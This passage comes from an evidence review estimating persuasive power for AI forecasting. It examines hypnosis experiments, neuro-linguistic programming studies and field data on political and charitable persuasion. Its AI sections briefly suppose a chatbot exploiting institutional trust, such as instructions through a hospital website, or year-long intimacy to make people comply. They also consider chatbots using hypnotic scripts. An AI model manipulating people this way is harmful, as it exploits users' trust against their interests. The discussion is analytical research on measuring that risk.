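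*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (2019) reports that many researchers have since stopped asking whether hypnosis is a special state, because they do not find the question useful for designing experiments. We can also estimate persuasive power without answering it. Even Kihlstrom, who argues for the special state, stresses that the striking effects occur in people who are already suggestible.

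### The snake and the acid

In 1939 L. W. Rowland, a psychologist at the University of Tulsa, asked hypnotised people to reach into a box and pick up a large, active rattlesnake. He told two of them it was a coil of rope. One reached for it at once and hit a sheet of invisible glass, while the other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Two others tried to grab the snake without being told it was anything else. Rowland also asked two hypnotised people to throw sulphuric acid at an assistant's face, and both did. For comparison, he asked 42 people who were not hypnotised to pick up the snake. All but one were badly frightened and would not go near the box.

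In 1952 P. C. Young ran a similar experiment with eight deeply hypnotised people, and seven of them tried to handle snakes and throw nitric acid. When he asked them about the same acts while they were awake, they recoiled. For years, writers cited the two studies as evidence that hypnosis could make people harm themselves or others.

Orne and Frederick Evans noticed that Rowland and Young had pressed hypnotised people hard to comply but had not pressed people who were awake in the same way, so neither comparison was fair. They therefore repeated Young's procedure with better comparison groups at the University of Sydney in 1960 (*Social control in the psychological experiment*, 1965).

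They chose six students who responded strongly to hypnosis and six who had not responded at all in at least two sessions. Evans told the second six to pretend to be deeply hypnotised and try to fool Orne, who would act as the hypnotist without knowing who was pretending. Each student sat in front of a box with a window and first took out a coin and a piece of chalk, then handled a gecko and a harmless tree snake. Three dangerous tasks followed:

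1. An assistant in thick gloves put a red-bellied black snake, one of Australia's most venomous, into the box, and Orne told the student to pick it up. A sheet of glass had silently come down across the window.
2. Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a beaker, let the student watch it eat away at a halfpenny for about a minute, and told the student to take the coin out with a bare hand. This acid was real, and the student then plunged the hand into a basin of soapy water.
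3. While washing the student's hand, Orne secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. He then told the student to throw it in the face of the assistant, who was Evans.

The glass was so hard to see that several members of the psychology department bruised their knuckles on it. Orne and Evans also tested students who were awake and not pretending, and varied whether Orne acted as if he expected them to comply.

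| Group | How Orne treated them | How many attempted the dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised (6) | Firm orders, as if he expected them to comply | Five attempted all three; the sixth was too upset by the gecko to continue |
| Pretending to be hypnotised (6) | The same, without knowing who was pretending | All six attempted all three |
| Awake, told they were ordinary controls (6) | Much the same | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of these refused to touch the snake |
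| Awake, treated like Rowland's comparison group (6) | Asked whether they would be willing, as if he expected them to refuse | Three reached for the snake; one attempted the acid tasks |
| The five who complied under hypnosis, awake the next day | Asked in the same doubtful way | Two attempted to pick up the snake and throw the acid; another took out the coin |

The first and last rows reproduce Young's result, since the same people who had obeyed under hypnosis mostly refused the next day. But all six pretenders had obeyed too, so this difference is weaker evidence for the power of hypnosis than it would seem without the other groups. Overnight, the hypnotised students' state of mind had changed, but so had Orne's manner, which now suggested that he did not expect them to obey.

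Another six students skipped the harmless tasks, to test whether these had led people step by step towards the dangerous ones. Three of the six still attempted at least one dangerous task. Orne and Evans drew little from this because they had muddled the procedure and pressed some of these students harder than others.

Interviewed afterwards, nearly all the students who had complied said they had felt quite safe, though the tasks had frightened or disgusted them. They trusted that responsible scientists would not let anyone come to harm. The experimenters had taken precautions, but the students guessed wrongly what these were. None of them suspected the glass, and they assumed that someone had removed the snake's fangs or venom. Some thought the acid was not really acid, even as they put a hand into it. Others thought Evans would be able to duck, and one thought he was an illusion produced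 by mirrors.

Orne and Evans also informally showed the tasks to faculty colleagues and pressed them to try. All of them refused, even to take the coin from the acid. They knew as well as the students did that no one would deliberately injure them, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment, so they had no reason to do as the experimenter said.

Five of the six hypnotised students and all six pretenders obeyed, so the experiment gave no sign that hypnosis made people more obedient. But it could hardly have shown such an effect, since all the pretenders obeyed without being hypnotised. Testing whether hypnosis adds anything would require a task that most people refuse when awake, even under the same pressure. Orne and Evans acknowledged this and wrote that their study allowed no conclusion about whether hypnosis could produce antisocial behaviour. Their study did show that Rowland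 and Young had not demonstrated that it could.

Hypnosis may still have affected how it felt to obey. The hypnotised students said they had been more passive and less worried about the consequences or the precautions than when awake. The pretenders seemed more hesitant about the snake but more violent with the acid, and some threw the beaker as well as its contents. These impressions came from Evans, who knew which students were pretending, so they are weaker evidence than the counts.

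### Why a decisive experiment is so hard to run

*Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* (Orne, 1972) points out that both sides of the argument could explain away contrary evidence. Believers could say that anyone who refused was not deeply enough hypnotised, and sceptics could say that anyone who obeyed had secretly wanted to do it. Since no result would count against either side, their claims fail the first of the six checks.

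A fair test would need an act that the person performing it believes is truly harmful. Experimenters cannot ethically allow such harm, and participants know this, so they can treat even an alarming request as safe. Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks, showed how much people will do in a laboratory without hypnosis.

Experiments with smaller misdeeds have not settled the matter. Several researchers asked hypnotised people to steal a dollar bill, pick up someone else's wallet or tear up supposedly important notes, and their results contradict one another. Experiments on whether people can resist suggestions also conflict. In the 1920s, Young asked people to choose one suggestion in advance and resist it under hypnosis, and they did. W. R. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and reported the opposite. In another report, a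 woman could not resist suggestions even when the hypnotist offered her money to resist. Orne thought the hypnotists' expectations probably explained the disagreement, since each tended to find what he believed. That is plausible, but he did not test it on these experiments.

Researchers have sometimes tried to avoid the problem by testing people outside the laboratory. Milton Kline, a psychologist who believed that hypnosis could produce antisocial acts, worked with a lawyer who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law. Under hypnosis, the lawyer exposed himself in what appeared to be a public place. Kline had arranged with the police to keep the public away, presumably without the lawyer's knowledge. This is better evidence than a laboratory task, because a lawyer has a lot to lose from such an act. But the lawyer had still agreed to take part in research, and he obeyed some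 hypnotists and not others. Without a comparison subject who was only pretending to be hypnotised, we can't tell whether hypnosis made the difference or whether he trusted some of the hypnotists to protect him.

### Crimes and abuse

The most serious objection to a sceptical view of hypnosis is that people have used it to do harm. Kline described three hypnotists who came to him for therapy and told him how they had exploited people. One, a doctor, said he had used hypnosis to seduce his patients. Another doctor grew angry with a patient who kept eating between meals against his instructions. He hypnotised her and suggested that if she ate between meals again, she would kill her pet dog. She did so, killed the dog, and had a psychotic episode.

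The psychiatrist Paul Reiter documented a criminal case in which a man robbed a bank after a hypnotist gave him a post-hypnotic suggestion to do so, meaning an instruction to carry out after the session ended. The court convicted the hypnotist as an accomplice and found the robber mentally deranged, but did not rule on whether hypnosis had caused the crime.

Orne replied that something else could explain what happened in each of these cases. He reviewed the legal cases and found none in which hypnosis had led to a harmful act without a long and intense relationship between the hypnotist and the subject. Patients may do a great deal for a therapist they depend on, and therapists have abused that dependence without using hypnosis. Orne compared hypnosis to a drink or two, which can give people an excuse for something they would not otherwise let themselves do. A hypnotist who believes in his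 own power may also make demands he would not have dared to make before.

Some of Orne's opponents, such as the psychologist John Watkins, thought a hypnotist could get someone to commit a harmful act by persuading them it was harmless, as Rowland tried to do by calling a rattlesnake a rope. Orne answered that hypnotised people always keep some grasp of what is real. People who can't see a chair because the hypnotist has suggested it isn't there still walk around it. In the 1880s the French psychologist Pierre Janet described a hypnotised woman who could apparently tell pretend acts from real ones. In front of an audience of magistrates, she stabbed people with rubber daggers and "poisoned" them with sugar. After the magistrates had left, some students suggested to her that she was alone and should undress, and she woke up at once.

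Orne's explanation is the simpler one, but the cases do not prove it. Showing that the relationship alone was enough would require comparing people in similar relationships with and without hypnosis, and no such comparison exists. Case reports also don't show how often hypnotists tried and failed. Orne went further than his evidence when he wrote that the research showed that hypnosis can't compel people to act against their deepest objections. His experiment with Evans had shown only that the best-known evidence for such a power was worthless. A fairer conclusion is that no one has shown that hypnosis has any coercive power of its own, and that if it does, that power is hard to distinguish from the influence of a trusted person.

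### What carries over to AI

The strongest effects of suggestion require a person who is suggestible and, as a rule, willing. Orne held that a hypnotist, and certainly a stranger, could not hypnotise people against their wishes or without their knowledge. The 42% reduction in pain is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot could do to someone who has not consented and does not want to change.

Hypnosis scales measure how strongly people respond to suggestions about their own bodies and perceptions, so the finding that 15% of people are highly suggestible doesn't mean an AI could persuade 15% of people of almost anything. Kihlstrom points out that there are several kinds of suggestibility, including the tendency to give in to leading questions in an interrogation, and that hypnosis is not related to all of them. Someone who responds to the suggestion that their arm is weightless may be as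 hard to persuade about politics or money as anyone else. Researchers would have to measure persuasion directly to estimate how many people are easy to persuade.

The snake and acid experiments are more relevant to AI because they show how trust in an institution can lead people to comply. The students were still using their judgement when they put their hands into acid, because they reasoned that a university would not let them get hurt. Orne noted that a dishonest person could stage a fake experiment and use the same trust to make people do real harm. An AI that gave instructions through a hospital's website or an employer's software might benefit from a similar assumption that someone responsible had checked them, and it would not need unusual skill with words. To test this, researchers could have the same AI make the same request in a trusted setting and in an unfamiliar one, and compare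 how many people complied.

Experiments have not shown that hypnosis can coerce people, but they do not put a ceiling on persuasion. They were small, the tasks were too easy to get people to do, and researchers could not ethically test the acts that would have mattered most. A forecaster should add nothing for a special hypnotic power, because there is no good evidence of one, but should not treat it as ruled out. The abuse cases also suggest that a long relationship of trust can lead people to do things they would refuse a stranger, whether or not hypnosis contributes. A chatbot that someone confides in every day for a year could gain that kind of trust, which a single-session experiment does not measure.

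## Reading the tests of neuro-linguistic programming

Neuro-linguistic programming, which Richard Bandler and John Grinder developed at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in the 1970s, is supposed to influence people through ordinary conversation. If its techniques worked, they would matter more to a forecast about AI than hypnosis does, because hypnosis generally needs a willing subject, while a chatbot could use these techniques on someone who had agreed only to chat. Researchers have been testing them for decades, mostly with poor results.

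### Three therapists and four claims

Grinder was a linguist and Bandler a student. The Skeptical Intelligencer (2008), a British sceptics' magazine, printed both an attack on their system and a defence by Andy Bradbury, who describes how it began. While editing a book on Fritz Perls, the founder of Gestalt therapy, Bandler learned to imitate him from recordings, including his German accent and chain-smoking. He then picked up the style of the family therapist Virginia Satir while running the sound equipment at her training sessions. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson recommended a third model, Milton Erickson, an American psychiatrist known for his hypnosis. The idea was to copy everything an admired person did until the imitator got the same results, then drop one element at a time to see which mattered.

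This is a reasonable way to find ideas worth testing. But Bandler and Grinder soon moved from describing three therapists to describing how people in general think, and Witkowski (2012), in *A Review of Research Findings on Neuro-Linguistic Programming*, points out that they skipped the experiments that would normally come between. By 1979 they were teaching that most people in the Americas, Europe and Africa shared one pattern of eye movements, and that the Basques were the only exception they knew of. Michael Heap, the psychologist who wrote the attack, once asked a workshop leader how anyone had found such things out. The man stared at him and flicked up a forefinger whenever Heap said "yes", but gave him no useful answer.

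The founders and their followers also advertised remarkable cures. Heap quotes claims that they could remove a phobia in less than an hour and that a single session, combined with hypnosis, could cure short sight or a common cold. Four other claims bear more directly on persuasion:

1. Each person prefers to think in one of the senses, usually sight, hearing or feeling, and reveals it by their choice of words. Someone who says "I see what you're saying" is literally making pictures.
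2. Eye movements show which sense a person is using at the moment. Looking up means pictures, looking sideways means sounds, and looking down to the right means feelings.
3. A speaker who matches the other person's sensory words, posture or breathing gains their trust.
4. A speaker can hide a command in an ordinary sentence. In "some people feel relaxed as soon as they sit here", a slight stress on "feel relaxed" is supposed to make the listener relax without noticing the instruction.

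### What the eyes give away

Witkowski collected eight controlled studies of the eye-movement claim, published between 1987 and 2003, and seven found no evidence for it. The researchers typically asked questions meant to call up a picture, a sound or a feeling, and checked whether people's eyes moved as predicted.

The exception was a 1987 experiment by Buckner and Meara with 48 students. Each student concentrated on a single thought in front of a camera and then said whether it had involved pictures, sounds or feelings. Trained observers watched the tapes without sound and noted any of the predicted eye movements. Their notes agreed with the students' reports for pictures and sounds, but not for feelings. The design was good because the observers heard nothing that could give the answer away, and the researchers did not have to assume that a question about a colour produces a picture. But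 if nearly everyone had the same pattern, most of the other studies should have found it too.

*Eye movements in response to different cognitive activities measured by eyetracking* (Marconi, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) used an eye tracker instead of human observers. Thirty-one right-handed volunteers looked at a cross on a black screen while listening to questions through headphones. The cross vanished at the end of each question, and the tracker recorded where they looked during the next five seconds. According to the theory, people should look up and to the left when asked about the colour of yesterday's shoes, and to the right when asked about inventing a melody.

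People moved their eyes more when a question needed thought. The first place they looked had no detectable relation to the type of question. Across all the places they looked, the direction varied with the question but was hardly ever the predicted one. People looked towards the predicted area more than expected only when asked to picture a large object, and then they also looked more towards two other areas.

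This pilot study provides weak evidence. The researchers had to discard about 40% of their data, and their warm-up test only partly reproduced eye movements reported in earlier research. Their test on all the places people looked also treated many glances from the same person as independent, which makes a pattern look more certain than it is. However, a practitioner of neuro-linguistic programming had advised them on the procedure, so it is harder to blame the result on ignorance of the theory.

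A popular version of the claim is that liars look up to their right because they are constructing an image instead of remembering one. Passmore and Rowson (2019), in *Neuro-linguistic-programming*, describe three studies of this by Richard Wiseman and colleagues, published in 2012. In the first, the researchers recorded people's eye movements as they lied or told the truth, and found that the movements did not match the pattern. In the second, they taught the pattern to one group but not another, and the trained group did no better at detecting lies. In the third, they studied high-profile press conferences, where the liars had far more at stake than a volunteer in a laboratory, and again found no significant difference between liars and truth-tellers.

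A defender could object that lying is not the same as constructing an image, since a liar may describe something that really happened on another day. That would defend the original claim about eye movements, but not their use to detect lies. The second study also tested what matters most for influence, which is whether someone who knows the pattern can do anything useful with it.

Passmore and Rowson also cite a less informative negative result, from a 2013 study of 33 business students in Abu Dhabi. For every kind of thought except remembering a picture, fewer than half of the students showed the predicted eye movement. But there were six kinds of thought, each with its own predicted direction. If the students had looked in those six directions at random, only about a sixth would have matched, so a result somewhat below half could even have favoured the theory. The study counts for little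 without a comparison with chance. The other evidence is still enough to refute the claim that eye movements reliably show what a stranger is thinking.

### Matching words and copying posture

Bandler and Grinder told therapists to use words that matched the sense, such as sight or touch, that a client's own words drew on. If a client said that things were heavy and that he couldn't handle them, the therapist should talk about feeling a weight and avoid saying "I see what you mean". They warned that mismatched words would badly damage communication.

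Three studies in Witkowski's review tested matching. In the most favourable, from 2000, an interviewer either matched or mismatched the language of 20 people, and those whose language was matched rated the interviewer as more empathic. The study was tiny and could not show whether matching had helped or mismatching had hurt. Another, with 99 male students, gave only weak support to the idea that people understand a speaker better when the two prefer the same sense. In the third, a hypnotist tailored the induction to the preferred sense of each of 60 students, but this made no difference to how deeply they were hypnotised.

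Explaining these results doesn't require a theory about the senses. If someone says "I can't get a grip on things" and the listener replies "so it's hard to get a grip", the reply shows that the listener was paying attention, and it would do so equally well if the phrase had nothing to do with touch. Christopher Sharpley, who reviewed 15 studies in 1984, thought that matching itself explained any benefit better than the theory did. In The Skeptical Intelligencer, Heap suggests that sensory words help only as part of matching someone's language in general. A better experiment would compare replies that repeat a person's sensory words with replies that repeat their other words. If both worked equally well, the sensory theory wouldn't be needed to explain the benefit.

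In any case, a persuader can't reliably match a person's preferred sense, because it is hard to identify. Sharpley concluded that neither eye movements nor people's own reports identified it, and another review, from 1983, found no reliable way to measure it.

Heap cites three studies from 1966 to 1976, all independent of neuro-linguistic programming and most of them older than it, that linked shared posture with better rapport. They don't show that copying someone's posture causes rapport, since people who already get on may fall into the same posture. Bradbury argues that later research on mimicry as a persuasion technique, which *New Scientist* reported in 2008, vindicates the system. He writes that some of the magazine's instructions were almost word for word what he had learned on a training course in the late 1980s. Even if the resemblance is real, evidence for mimicry doesn't make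 it any more likely that people have a preferred sense or that their eyes reveal it.

Mimicry therefore belongs with other ordinary causes of influence, such as liking and trust. It may help somewhat in persuading a person who is already listening. A language model can echo a user's phrasing without any training in neuro-linguistic programming. If this echoing does help, experiments with ordinary chatbots may already include some of the benefit.

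### Counting the successes and failures

Several reviewers have sorted the research into studies that support the system and studies that do not. These are the main counts, as Witkowski and Passmore and Rowson report them:

| Review | Studies counted | Supportive | Partly supportive or uncertain | Not supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpley, 1987 | 44 | 6 | 11 | 27 |
| Witkowski, 2010 | Studies with statistical results, from 63 articles in peer-reviewed journals | 18% | 27% | 55% |
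| Witkowski, 2012: basic claims | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Witkowski, 2012: techniques in use | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In 2010 Witkowski called neuro-linguistic programming "pseudoscientific rubbish". He counted the tests and found that most did not support it. Counting is crude, though, because it ignores effect size and gives a study of eight students the same weight as one of 190. His 2012 review includes both studies.

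Six of Sharpley's 44 studies came out significantly in favour of the claims. Chance alone would have produced only about one if none of the claims were true and each study had run a single test. But some studies probably ran several tests, and journals and universities may have kept more successes than failures. Some of the techniques may also have worked for ordinary reasons, as with matching.

An experiment that directly measures persuasion is better evidence about influence than a count of studies. Paul Dixon and colleagues ran one in 1986 with 98 students, comparing neuro-linguistic programming with other ways of delivering a persuasive message, including a placebo. According to Witkowski's summary, the technique made no difference to the students' attitudes or behaviour, and a direct message was more persuasive than the alternatives. An experiment this small could have missed a slight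 benefit, but a technique that gave a speaker unusual power over listeners should have beaten a direct message.

In 1984 the US Army's research institute asked for an independent assessment of several methods that promoters said would improve soldiers' performance. The resulting National Research Council committee report, Druckman and Swets (1988), describes neuro-linguistic programming as a set of procedures for changing another person's behaviour and beliefs, and refers to evidence that the kind of specialised senses it assumes are implausible. Swets and Bjork wrote in *Enhancing Human Performance*, a summary of the committee's work, that the committee had found little or no scientific evidence that the system helps people influence one another. They put it in the same category as psychokinesis (moving objects with the mind). According to the National Research Council's *Background* (1991),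 the Army then became less interested in training officers to use neuro-linguistic programming.

### Whether the tests were fair

Defenders of neuro-linguistic programming complain that researchers have tested a distorted version of it. In 1985 Eric Einspruch and Bruce Forman examined 39 studies and argued that they had methodological errors and that the researchers didn't understand the system well enough to test it. Sharpley responded with a review of 44 studies, which included those they had criticised, and concluded that the data still didn't support the system's principles.

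Bradbury makes the complaint at greater length in The Skeptical Intelligencer, and some of it is fair. Most of the studies in Heap's original review were student dissertations. One was about a form of hypnosis that, according to Bradbury, had nothing to do with neuro-linguistic programming. He also objects that Heap never said how many of his 63 studies favoured the system. Bradbury puts the share at about half of the 61 he considered himself.

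Bradbury's own list is shorter than that, with 27 studies, or 44% of the total, that he thinks gave at least partial support. One of them is the paper by Einspruch and Forman, which criticises other people's experiments. He marks another five as studies whose authors thought they had contradicted the system. Removing these six leaves 21 studies, about a third of the total. He also judged the studies mostly by their abstracts, which can't show whether participants and scorers knew what to expect.

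Bradbury mainly argues that Bandler and Grinder never claimed that people stick to one sense. In 1979 they told a seminar that everyone uses all the senses all the time and can switch between them. He adds that people can switch about every 30 seconds and that eye movements come in sequences, so nobody should expect a particular movement to go with a particular sense. On this view, a study that found people switching senses confirmed the theory.

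But in 1976 Bandler and Grinder had written that each person has a "most highly valued representational system", their term for the preferred sense, and that a therapist could identify it by listening to the person's choice of words. They presented the eye movements as something anyone could learn to read from a simple chart. Researchers who tested these claims were testing what the founders had published. The revised theory might be true, but it is of little use to a persuader, who can't read or match a preferred sense that may change within half a minute and that the eyes don't reliably reveal.

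Bradbury also notes that Bandler and Grinder said they cared only about "what works", not whether their theories were true. By that standard, their methods must produce results even if their claims about eyes and senses are wrong. Bradbury's evidence of results is three sessions that Bandler filmed at Marshall University in West Virginia. Each took less than half an hour and dealt with a problem that had resisted earlier treatment, and the university checked the results about eight months later. Three cases without a comparison group are weak evidence.

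The techniques could still work, but only for experts. Researchers could test this by having certified practitioners and equally experienced persuaders without the training make the same request of randomly chosen people. The results of therapy trials, some of which used certified practitioners, are not encouraging.

### The favourable results in therapy and at work

The best evidence for neuro-linguistic programming comes from people who sought it as a treatment or attended a course. In a 2010 randomised trial that Witkowski includes, 106 people had either this kind of psychotherapy or no treatment, and the treated group ended up with fewer symptoms and a better quality of life. The benefit was real, but nearly any course of sessions with an attentive therapist might have produced it. A study of 30 asthma patients had the same weakness, because those who got the techniques on top of their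 usual care also got more attention than the others.

A 1987 comparison did control for attention, using a placebo treatment. The technique it tested changes how people picture a disturbing memory, for example by changing whether the image is in colour or moving. People who received the technique reported more change in their feelings and were more satisfied than people who received the placebo, but it did not provide the permanent cure that practitioners claimed. Roderique‐Davies (2009), in *Neuro‐linguistic programming*, concludes that all the evidence for the system's effectiveness is anecdotal, which goes too far given results like these.

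Passmore and Rowson also summarise a review of health research that Sturt and colleagues published in 2012. Among 1,459 search results, the reviewers found ten usable studies, on conditions including anxiety, weight and drug use. Four of the five randomised trials found no significant difference between the groups, and the fifth was the psychotherapy trial with 106 people. Every practitioner whose training the studies described had a certificate in neuro-linguistic programming, so the usual complaint about untrained researchers does not explain the failures. The reviewers found too little evidence to recommend the system for any health problem, but stressed that the research was sparse and poor and had not firmly shown the system to be ineffective.

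Studies of employees report better results, but their methods are open to doubt. Kotera, Sheffield and Van Gordon (2018), in *The applications of neuro‐linguistic programming in organizational settings*, found seven that met their criteria and concluded that training in neuro-linguistic programming can improve self-esteem and reduce stress at work. However, they doubted the studies' methods and called the benefits "overpromised and undersupported". Goljović (2024), in *Dismantling the Hype*, used stricter criteria and included only four studies, each with between 36 and 67 people. All four had favourable results, but none described how it controlled who went into which group.

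One of the four studies split 60 nurses into two groups, and stress fell only in the group that had the training. The training took place over six months in 18 three-hour sessions. Time away from a critical care ward with sympathetic colleagues might reduce stress whatever the course was about. In another, *The effect of neurolinguistic programming on organisational and individual performance*, hospitality staff scored higher on three of four measures after a course of two or three days. But Goljović notes that this study had no control group, so the staff may have improved for other reasons or given the answers they thought the trainers wanted.

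Better studies might confirm some of these benefits, but they would still only be evidence about how people feel after choosing or attending a programme meant to help them. If a nurse feels less stressed after 54 hours of training, that isn't evidence that she has become better at changing a stranger's mind, or that someone could use the training to change her mind against her wishes.

### Commands hidden in sentences

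Researchers have barely tested the fourth claim, about hidden commands, which may sound the most threatening. None of the 21 studies in Witkowski's tables names hidden commands as the technique under test. The claim about eye movements, by contrast, has repeatedly failed when tested.

There is little reason to expect much from hidden commands. The listener hears the words and is only supposed to miss that they are an instruction. The nearest techniques with good evidence are open suggestions, which work best on people who are suggestible and willing, and subliminal words, whose effects are small and brief where they exist at all. Nothing in the research on either technique implies that stressing two words in a sentence would make people do something they did not want to do. A speaker who talks about relaxing in a calm voice might well relax a listener, but the subject and the voice could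 do that without a command.

The claim would be easy to test. A researcher could record the same request twice, once with the supposed command stressed and once with the stress on other words, and play each version to a different group of 5,000 people. The listeners would not know that there were two versions, and the researcher would count how many did as the speaker asked. If about 20% complied, the confidence interval would extend about 1.6 percentage points either side of the estimated difference, so the experiment could rule out anything larger than a very small effect.

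### Chatbots with hypnotic scripts

Some people expect AI to revive these techniques. In 2024, the cartoonist Scott Adams promoted the idea that chatbots trained on "Ericksonian" scripts would gain hypnotic power. These scripts imitate the indirect style associated with Milton Erickson, in which the hypnotist says "you may notice your hand growing lighter" instead of giving an order. A language model can produce any amount of text in this style.

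Training a model on Erickson's words repeats what Bandler did with the recordings of Perls, and it has the same weakness. A good imitation may reproduce everything a famous therapist said but not what made his patients improve, which may have been his reputation, their hopes or the months they spent with him. Heap thinks that admirers have vastly exaggerated Erickson's contribution to hypnosis. If a technique does not work, using it fluently adds nothing. It may even do harm by taking the place of something better, as the direct message in Dixon's experiment suggests.

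A scripted chatbot could still persuade people, and its users might easily credit the script. Chatbots are already persuasive without one, so a test has to compare the scripted chatbot with the same model arguing for the same thing, at the same length, in its normal style. The test also has to control for the label "hypnotist", because people respond more strongly to suggestions when they think they are being hypnotised. A fair experiment would have four groups, two with the script and two without, and would tell one group in each pair that the chatbot was a hypnotist. If only the label made a difference, any chatbot could get the same benefit by calling itself a hypnotist, though probably only with users who wanted to be hypnotised.

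Until such an experiment finds otherwise, a chatbot's knowledge of neuro-linguistic programming should not raise a forecaster's estimate of its persuasive power. A model that could see its users through a camera would gain nothing from Bandler and Grinder's chart of eye movements either. It might learn something useful from faces and voices by other means, but only tests of the model itself could show that.

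## Setting the baseline: how far people move other people

If hypnosis and neuro-linguistic programming add nothing to a forecast, the estimate has to start from what people achieve by ordinary means. Researchers have run controlled experiments on advertising, doorstep arguments, requests for favours and direct orders. The effects range from about a tenth of a percentage point to more than sixty. Much of the difference depends on what the persuader wanted, whether the persuader was in the room, and how soon researchers measured the result.

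### Campaigns and advertisements

American elections provide some of the best evidence, because campaigns can choose at random which voters to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments of this kind and ran nine more. In the existing experiments, a letter, call, visit or advertisement in the last two months before a general election raised support for the candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that contact wins over one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

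A single experiment can give a very different impression from the average. In one, the candidate knocked on doors in person, and the estimated effect was 20.7 points, more than a hundred times the average, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 41.

Kalla and Broockman think this is because voters have already heard the arguments by autumn, and the party label tells most of them how to vote. Contact has a larger effect when party labels don't help voters choose. In ballot measures, where people vote on a proposal instead of a candidate, it moved the vote by 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). The canvassing organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary, where all the candidates belonged to the same party. In the final weeks of the 2016 general election, the same organisation's experiments found no effect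 on how people meant to vote. Its earlier success makes incompetent canvassing an unlikely explanation.

Timing matters too. In late August 2016, the organisation's canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points. When the researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day, the effect had disappeared. Rival campaigns didn't know which voters had been contacted, so they can't have caused these null results by targeting those voters with replies.

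There may be one exception. The organisation used its early experiments to find the kinds of voters who responded, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017). They warn that such exceptions could be flukes, and the evidence comes partly from comparisons that were not randomised. If the result is real, a persuader who can run many experiments gains something by learning whom to talk to.

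Television advertising has similarly small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Each week they showed some people one or two new political advertisements and others an advertisement for car insurance, then immediately asked both groups about the candidates. The political advertisements moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

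A small average could hide large effects on particular groups, so Coppock and colleagues looked for them. They compared Democrats with Republicans and independents, attacks with positive messages, and swing states with safe ones, and found only small differences. This makes it unlikely that matching advertisements to groups would have produced large effects, though it can't rule out a few unusually persuadable individuals within a group. They also point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidates' popularity, readers would have seen four experiments, with the advertisement appearing to backfire in three, and theorists would have had to invent explanations for a pattern produced by chance.

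The effects of persuasion on real votes are no more impressive than those measured in surveys, where people's answers may not match how they vote. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised online advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times and measured their effect on the Democrats' share of the vote in each precinct. The estimate was small and fairly precise.

### Asking in person

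People are easier to persuade to do something they already approve of, especially face to face. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated persuasion rates, which leave out people who were already convinced, for experiments and natural experiments going back to the 1920s. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, the persuasion rate was 1.0% for posted reminders to vote and 15.6% for doorstep visits. The visits produced nearly nine extra voters for every 100 people the canvassers reached.

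Charities do better still in person. In one door-to-door appeal in North Carolina, 36% of the households visited opened the door and 10.8% gave money, so about 30% of those that answered gave. Some may have given mainly to avoid the awkwardness of refusing. By post, a Swiss charity got donations from 12.2% of the people it wrote to, and from 20.6% when it enclosed four postcards as a gift.

Small details of a message can occasionally matter as much as its substance. A South African lender found that adding a photograph of a woman to a letter raised the loan application rate from 8.5% to 9.1%, the same effect as cutting the interest rate from 6.5% to 4.5%. Either change persuaded fewer than one more customer in a hundred to apply, so the photograph was less powerful than the comparison suggests.

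Long exposure to a biased source can have a larger effect than a single message. When cable companies began to carry Fox News, the Republican share of the vote in those towns rose by only 0.4 percentage points. But the channel's audience there grew by only 3.7% of the population, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that it convinced 11.6% of the viewers who did not already agree with it. That took up to four years of viewing, so the estimate should not be compared with the effect of one advertisement.

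### Ten minutes on a doorstep

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) is the best-known evidence that a short conversation can change a deeply held attitude. In the study, 56 canvassers in Miami talked to voters for about ten minutes each about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters for their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to talk about a time when someone had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to see a similarity between that experience and what transgender people go through.

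The design addressed several problems in persuasion research. Voters first filled in an online survey that seemed unrelated to the visit, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a canvasser's visit about either transgender people or recycling. The 501 who came to the door received follow-up surveys in which only a few of the dozens of questions concerned transgender people. They had little reason to connect the survey with the canvasser, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had. Demand characteristics are therefore a less likely explanation for the results than in an experiment that asks the same question immediately before and after an argument.

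The conversations made people's feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference was still there after three months. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

In the first two follow-up surveys, the conversations appeared to make no difference to support for a law against discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they filed their reasoning in advance and added a definition to the question. From then on, people who had discussed the subject were more supportive than the recycling group by 0.36 on a seven-step scale, or about 6 points out of 100. The gap remained after the researchers showed both groups a hostile advertisement. At three months it was 0.30, but this was only just significant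 on a lenient test.

These voters were not typical. The researchers invited 68,378 people to take the first survey, 1,825 took it, and 501 of those came to the door. The experiment shows what happens when people agree to talk, but most of those invited never reached that stage.

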